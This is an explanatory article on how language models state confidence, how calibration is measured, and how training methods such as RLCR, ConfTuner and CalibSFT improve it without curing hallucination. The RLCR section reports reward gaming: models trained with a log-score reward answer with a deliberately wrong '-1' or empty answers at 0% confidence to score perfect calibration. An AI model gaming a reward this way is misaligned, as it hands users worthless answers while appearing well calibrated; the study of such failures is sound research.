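# Limits of verbalized confidence: hallucination and bias that remain after calibration training

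## What a model's stated confidence is and how it is checked

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call a false statement presented as fact a *hallucination*. One partial remedy is to have the model state how likely each of its answers is to be right, either as a number or in a phrase like "fairly sure". This statement is the model's *verbalized confidence*. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model might write "Canberra, 97%". Asked where a minor eighteenth-century painter was born, it might name a town and add "40%", or it might decline to answer, which the literature calls *abstention*.

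A model's stated confidence helps a reader only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Models often fall short of this, so researchers use *calibration training*, which is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that teaches a model to state calibrated confidence, through either supervised or reinforcement learning. The most harmful failure is the *confident error*, a wrong answer given with high confidence, because a reader who trusts the number will not check the answer.

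### Four quantities that go by the name of confidence

Papers on the subject use "confidence" to mean at least four different quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model states in its reply, such as "85%". The model generates that number by the same process as the rest of the reply, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number is right. The advantage of verbalized confidence is that it works for any model that outputs language, and people with no technical knowledge can ask for it, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*.

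Token probability is the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string, which can differ from the model's confidence in the claim. If a claim has twenty natural phrasings, each may have a low probability even when that confidence is high. A false sentence can also have a high probability because each word follows naturally from the last. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". A common workaround, P(True), appears in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct, and the probability of the token "True" is taken as its confidence.

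*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning rather than wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect hallucinations. Researchers ask the model the same question several times (ten in the 2024 paper), group the answers so that two share a group when each implies the other, and compute the entropy of the groups. This is minus the sum of p × log p, where p is a group's share of the probability. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group, so the entropy is zero. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named one variant of a protein and sometimes another; an even split between two groups gives an entropy of 0.69. *Output consistency* is a simpler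 measure of how strongly the repeated answers concentrate on a single one. Both measures rate a model as fully certain when it gives the same wrong answer every time, a limitation that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge for semantic entropy.

Finally, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, on a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output), using answers whose correctness they already know. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that early probes of this kind distinguished true statements from false ones with 60–80% accuracy and did better than methods based on output probabilities. It is harder to establish whether a probe reads something the model already represents, because the probe can learn the task from its training examples, as *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions.

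Different readings of a model's confidence can disagree on the same answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probability that a forecasting model wrote at the end of each forecast. The written probabilities were about right below 0.5 but much too high above it. Forecasts at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. The probe's average error was about half that of the written probabilities. *Not One Belief* also reports a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind its verbalized confidence. If that holds generally, a model's activations can contain a fair estimate of its reliability even when its stated confidence has little to do with that estimate.

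### Calibration and its measures

The formal definition of calibration is short:

P(correct | stated confidence = q) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

In words, a fraction q of the answers with stated confidence q should be right. This is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer at 70% does not refute the 70%, whether it is right or wrong. The definition also depends on which questions are in the collection, so a model can satisfy it over a whole test even if its stated confidence is too high on law and too low on chemistry. *Subgroup calibration* is the stricter requirement that the equation hold within each group of questions or people.

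Real tests have too few answers at each exact value of q to check the equation directly. Researchers usually compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE) instead. They group answers with similar confidence, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. The *Brier score*, which needs no groups, is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

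Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² = 12.6 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 | 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 9.6 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The Brier score is (12.6 + 9.6) / 100 = 0.222. More than half of the Brier score comes from the 15 wrong answers at 90%, each of which has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a wrong answer at 60%.

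The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which matters for training. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives the best expected score. The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% has a perfect ECE. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) warns that the ECE also changes with the width of the groups. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, it cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence does show this, and in the example the result is 78% − 69%, or 9 points too high.

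*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which none of the above measures. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the AUROC, for a probe, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and the two tie in 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than chance. Relabelling the 90% answers as 75% would bring the ECE to zero without changing the AUROC. On real models, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for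 P(True), over 30 combinations of model and task.

All these measures assume that the answer key is correct, but keys can contain errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and revised the faulty items. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error, computed from its self-reported confidence, fell from 56 to 49 on the full set and from 74 to 45 on the revised items alone. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the key.

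### From GPT-3 to the first broad tests

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to get a model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic, where they could generate questions at will and where GPT-3's abilities differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not help. For each type of problem, they measured how often GPT-3 answered correctly and used that share as the target for its stated confidence. The training set contained about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples.

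Lin and colleagues then tested the model on questions unlike those in training. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points, compared with 34 for the probability of the answer tokens and 31 for a baseline that stated the same number every time. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse than the constant baseline, with a gap of 19 points compared with 8.5. Lin and colleagues call the result moderate calibration under a change of task, which seems fair for the first set and generous for the second. They also note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated speaker, without its numbers reflecting its own internal state.

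A year later, Tian and colleagues found that some models could state useful confidence numbers without such training. They tested assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. RLHF tends to make token probabilities less reliable because it pushes probability onto the preferred answer regardless of how likely that answer is to be correct. The researchers therefore asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and compared this with the frequency of the most common answer over ten samples. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.140 with sampling to 0.068 with the stated number, and GPT-4's fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each often helped further. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four. On TruthfulQA, a set of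 questions built around common misconceptions, the single-guess ECE was still 0.389, and the models confidently stated falsehoods that are widespread in human writing.

Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. Across five models and eight datasets, the stated values lay mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, a pattern they suspect imitates how people express confidence. When the models were simply asked for a number, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 down to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even the best model's stated confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A low ECE can also be misleading. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% on every item. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its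 stated confidence gave no information about which answers were right. On the same problems, agreement among five sampled answers from GPT-3.5 gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for its stated confidence.

### Untrained confidence in 2026

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 as the developers had released them, without adding any calibration training. Five were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. Each model stated its confidence as a probability between 0 and 1, and on multiple-choice questions it gave a probability for every option. The researchers calculated the ECE using ten equal bands of confidence, plus an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%.

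On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied a good deal between models, as two of OpenAI's models show.

| Question set | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: stated | o3: right | o3: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
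| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 76% | 52% | 54% |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 55% | 60% | 54% | 54% |

The logic puzzles are the telling row. GPT-4o, a chat model, found them very hard, and o3, a reasoning model, found them easy, yet the two stated nearly the same confidence. One came out 50 points overconfident and the other 15 points underconfident. (In the HaluEval row, "right" is the share of supplied answers that were true, which the researchers fixed beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same answers, rated them 96% likely to be correct on average.)

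Comparisons like this mix difficulty with subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. It gives the model a person's sex and the age they have reached, then asks the model to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The US Social Security Administration's life tables give the chance of dying at each age, and adding up those chances over the interval around the guess gives the true probability that the death falls within it. A sensible forecaster would be almost certain of guessing within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, but would give a low probability to guessing within one year for a man of unknown age.

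At the one-year radius, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. At twenty years, it averaged 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the *hard-easy effect*, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

Ten of the eleven models guessed nearly as well as possible, scoring between 53% and 54.5%, when the best possible answers would have averaged 56.8%. The models differed more in their confidence, which averaged 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% for Claude Haiku 3. Haiku's overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, as happens when stated confidence hardly changes. The reasoning models were much better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models. They also rounded less. Multiples of five made up 61% of their stated values,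 compared with 91% for the chat models.

The models may have memorized some of the answers, because the life tables are public. The researchers found strong signs of memorized table values in 22% of responses, rising to about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy pattern remained when they kept only the "clean" responses, those with no such signs. The advantage of the reasoning models is less certain, because three of the five have fewer than 50 clean responses each. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 has 692, with an ECE of 0.037 on them, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had set no rule for scoring them.

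The hard-easy effect can arise without a tendency to boast. If stated confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the effect in people, and they acknowledge that part of the nine-point average overconfidence they measured comes from choosing questions hard enough to produce it. With easier questions, they might have found the models underconfident.

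Some newer models are still poorly calibrated, and a model's calibration can vary widely by task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private questions to 15 frontier models and scored their stated confidence by the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of random guessing with calibrated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while Llama 4 Maverick stated 87.5% confidence and was right 58.3% of the time. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agentic question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers 90–100% confidence, and the tested models as a group were right far less often than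 that. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol was given 100 open conjectures in geometry and greatly overestimated its chances of resolving them, but its ratings were still useful for identifying the promising ones.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Psychologists and statisticians call overconfidence a bias because the stated confidence is too high more often than it is too low. This bias is in the confidence itself, and an ECE or a signed gap will detect it. *Social bias* is a systematic difference in answers that depends on a person's group when the group should not matter. For example, if a model is given a text about a doctor and a nurse and answers, without evidence in the text, that the nurse is the woman, the answer is socially biased at any stated confidence. Lowering that confidence from 95% to 60% may correct the overconfidence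 without changing the social bias.

A model's stated confidence can itself be biased. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer questions as an expert, a layman, or a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence changed with the role in ways that followed stereotypes.

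## How models are trained to state calibrated confidence

Lin and colleagues had to give GPT-3 a target confidence for every training question, but many newer methods don't need targets. The model states its confidence, and training penalizes it based on that confidence and whether the answer was right. This works only if the penalty is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, so that the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

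### Penalties that favour the true probability

A simpler penalty than the Brier score is the distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one, but this penalty is not proper. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.48 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Training on this penalty would push the model to state 100% confidence whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

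The Brier score squares the distance. If p is the answer's chance of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The stated number affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and grows with the square of the error. For p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 at a stated 60%, 0.28 at 80% and 0.40 at 100%. The 0.24 that remains at 60% comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no choice of number can reduce it.

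The logarithmic (log) score is also proper. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty grows without limit as the model's stated confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. This difference matters when training also rewards right answers.

An answer that the model has already written is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information and computing power can still be uncertain about which, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. In practice, the "true chance" p in these formulas is the share of right answers among all those that the model cannot tell apart.

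### The RLCR reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake, so this training favours guessing. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

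R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column of the table gives the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

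Ordinary reinforcement learning would pay 0.60 for this answer at every level of confidence.

Adding a calibration term creates a risk. A model could avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving a nonsense answer and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this does not pay. The theorem has two parts:

- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right.
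- Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts follow from a line of algebra. The expected reward is p for correctness minus the average Brier penalty, which comes to

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

When the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, the second term is zero and the expected reward is p². That reward is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong, 0.36 for one with a 60% chance of being correct, and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance, so the model always gets a higher expected reward by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

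A reward of 1 for a right answer is the smallest that guarantees this. If a right answer earned only 0.5, the expected reward at honest confidence p would be p² − 0.5p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. The model would then do better by giving nonsense at 0% confidence than by honestly attempting a hard question. More generally, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, that maximum is 1.

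For the log score, the difference has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for being right is large enough to make an honest attempt always score better than a deliberately wrong answer. With a reward of 1, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or about −0.07, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The honest attempt earns more only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

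Damani and colleagues built a small task to provoke this failure. They showed the model up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed the model to answer −1, which is never right, with 0% confidence. After training with the log score, the model answered −1 on nearly every question, with an accuracy of zero and a perfect ECE. After training with the Brier score, it made real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The failure may be less likely on ordinary questions. A log-score version trained on the question set HotpotQA did not fail this way, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%) and slightly less calibrated (an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03). The toy prompt explicitly offered an answer that is always wrong, which may have made this strategy easier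 for the model to find.

Without any reward for right answers, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers on HotpotQA with 0% confidence, which resulted in zero accuracy and a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). Applying the calibration reward only to the part of the response after the answer prevented this collapse, but the resulting confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53.

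### RLCR on the subjects it was trained on

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters. They prompted the model to reason, answer, analyse what might be wrong with the answer, and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. The model generated 32 responses to each training question. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then made responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. Responses that followed the required format received an additional reward.

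HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues supplied eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 training questions, but left out one of the two needed paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third. The model was therefore trained on many questions that the text did not answer. A separate training run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost without error.

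The next table gives results on new questions from the same subjects. The HotpotQA test included both paragraphs needed to answer each question, and the mathematics figures are averages over three test sets. Confidence is the number the model stated, except in the classifier row, where it comes from a second model of the same size that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

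| Training | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Maths: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

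After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer on HotpotQA, so its confidence didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

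The gain in discrimination was more modest. A model with RLCR's accuracy could state 62% confidence for every answer and have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones improved the score only a little. The model did have some of this ability, since it used the whole range of confidence and its accuracy rose with its stated confidence. Discrimination was stronger where information was visibly missing, with an AUROC of 0.80 on test questions that lacked some of the needed paragraphs.

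In mathematics, RLCR matched the classifier's ECE but was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The model's written analyses of its own solutions tended to be generic, so Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This supervised warm-up raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also tried rewarding abstention, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they asked this model for its confidence after training, its ECE was 0.31. This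 kind of reward teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below one half, but little about how far above or below.

The effect also depends on the starting model. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, so much of the overconfidence remained.

### ConfTuner: the Brier score without reinforcement learning

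A model can also learn from the Brier score through supervised fine-tuning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with the model's token probabilities. Their method has the model answer a question and begin the phrase "Confidence:". At that point, the program reads off the probability of each permitted number from 0 to 100, and rescales these probabilities so that they sum to 1. It then computes the *tokenized Brier score*:

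loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier penalty the model would incur on average if it chose its number at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.08. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so a wrong answer lowers the probability of "90" and a right answer raises it.

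Li and colleagues prove that the tokenized score is proper in the sense that the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all its probability on the number closest to the answer's true chance of being right. This is because the expected loss is a weighted average of the individual numbers' expected losses, and by the same algebra as before, the number closest to the true chance has the lowest expected loss. If that chance is 0.667, the model should write 67.

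The method requires only one response per question and no estimate of the right confidence. Li and colleagues used it to train on 2,000 HotpotQA questions in about four minutes on four GPUs. SaySelf, an earlier method, derives its confidence targets from agreement among repeated answers, which required 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions.

The stated confidence of three models on new HotpotQA questions changed as follows. Accuracy is lower than in the RLCR experiments, where the prompt included supporting paragraphs. Here the prompt contained only the question and some worked examples.

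| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 31.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 29.0% | 28.6% |

Llama's result is about as good as RLCR's. Qwen's result illustrates that the theorem describes the minimum of the loss but does not guarantee that training reaches it. Li and colleagues similarly list as a limitation that calibration in practice also depends on data quality, model design and how optimization proceeds.

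When Llama had to state its confidence before answering, its ECE after training was 0.07 instead of 0.04, which suggests that having the written answer helps the model judge whether it is right. The researchers also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, so a different, weaker model can usefully estimate an answer's reliability.

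### Why reinforcement learning can get stuck on a few numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, argue that this limits RLCR and similar methods. Before any calibration training, they collected ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. All three models mostly stated a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

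Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the *confidence prior*, and they prove that a concentrated prior slows learning. The push that training gives a number is proportional to the probability that the model already states it. Suppose a type of answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states 95% with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. The average Brier penalty is about 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. Yet the upward push on 30% is only 0.01 × (0.628 − 0.21), or about 0.004, where 0.628 is the model's average penalty across both numbers. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. The slope of ConfTuner's loss contains the same factor, so supervised training on the Brier score may also start slowly from a concentrated prior.

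Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, also fell, from just over 0.7 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The model had lowered its confidence overall without getting better at identifying its mistakes. After RLCR, accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

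Discrimination was better in the test results than in the training records. RLCR alone raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-8B across eight mathematics benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.82. The results differ possibly because the training batches kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, which excluded the very easy and very hard questions, whose answers are the easiest to tell apart. A concentrated prior seems to limit improvement in discrimination but not prevent it.

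The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It spreads the model's stated confidence over the whole scale, so that the later training has more numbers to compare. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the program records the share of right answers.
2. Each response receives a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3.
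3. The program selects equally many responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many problems always or never.
4. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the right ones, so that it does not copy its own mistakes.

The targets in the second step average to the model's success rate on the problem. In the example, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove that the best single number for each question therefore stays the same under any strictly proper scoring rule. The proof covers the targets only before the third step, where balancing changes the mix of responses. The researchers rely on experiments to show that balancing does little harm.

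They then tested five methods that reward calibrated confidence, with and without CalibSFT. These results are for stated confidence, averaged over the eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | ECE without CalibSFT | ECE with CalibSFT | AUROC without CalibSFT | AUROC with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
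| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Discrimination improved for every method, while the gain in ECE ranged from large (C3RL) to slight (CoCA). Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average.

CalibSFT is a poor substitute for RLCR, the reinforcement learning that follows it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model was right 94% of the time before calibration training and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. CalibSFT alone raised the ECE to 0.31, presumably because the balanced training set had taught the model to state low confidence too often for such easy problems. Adding RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03.

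### What the training measures

All these methods compare the model's stated confidence with a correctness label on the training questions. The calibration term contains no information about the right answer beyond whether the model's own answer matched it. RLCR also rewards right answers, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but its accuracy on HotpotQA and mathematics ended within a point of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. Accuracy on HotpotQA was slightly lower after training with ConfTuner. If a model lacks a fact, calibration training can at most lower the confidence it states in its wrong answer.

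In one example, Damani and colleagues asked two models who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The ordinarily trained model named Laurence C. Smith and stated 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" and stated 25%, after an analysis that included a remark that the name was not well known in the field. The lower confidence is an improvement for a reader who sees it, but the answer is still a hallucination.

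A model trained on exact-match labels learns to estimate its chance of matching the answer key, which can differ from its chance of being right. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the key was "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" and stated 40% confidence. That answer is wrong under the exact-match rule, although many readers would accept it.

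Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR's calibration error on other subjects is often still high in absolute terms, and that the model may state high confidence in several contradictory answers. Li and colleagues leave open how well ConfTuner would work in more complex conversations and with more varied expressions of doubt.

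## Why calibrated confidence does not make an answer right

Suppose calibration training worked perfectly, so that every confidence a model stated matched its share of right answers at that level. The model would still give wrong answers, some of them with high confidence. The argument has four premises:

1. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 95%, about 50 of them are wrong. If only 10 were wrong, the model would be underconfident.
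2. The 50 wrong answers carry the same number as the 950 right ones, so the number can't help a reader pick them out.
3. A model can be calibrated without any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It only has to state its average accuracy every time.
4. Calibration training compares the model's confidence with a correctness label, and supplies no missing facts.

Calibration determines the error rate at each level of confidence, but not the number of errors. If two models are perfectly calibrated, one that gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence will make about ten times as many confident errors as one that gives 1,000. Knowing the error rate doesn't make any particular answer right, but it lets a reader decide whether one error in twenty is acceptable for their purpose.

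Weather forecasters have long known that a calibrated forecast can be useless. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning is trivially calibrated. That forecast is the same every day, so it can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### How much of the Brier score is calibration

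The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a formula named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Sort the answers by stated confidence. Let wₖ be the share of answers with confidence qₖ, let aₖ be the accuracy of those answers, and let a be the accuracy over all answers. Then

- reliability = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)², the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite its name, lower is better, and a calibrated model scores zero.
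- resolution = Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)², the extent to which accuracy differs between levels of confidence. Higher is better. A model that always states the same number scores zero.
- uncertainty = a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the model is right.

The formula comes from averaging the Brier penalty over all confidence levels. Within one level, the average penalty is aₖ(1 − aₖ) + (qₖ − aₖ)². The second term averages to the reliability. The first term averages to a minus the average of aₖ². Since the average of aₖ² is a² plus the resolution, this equals a(1 − a) minus the resolution. The formula is exact when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, and approximate when a group covers a range.

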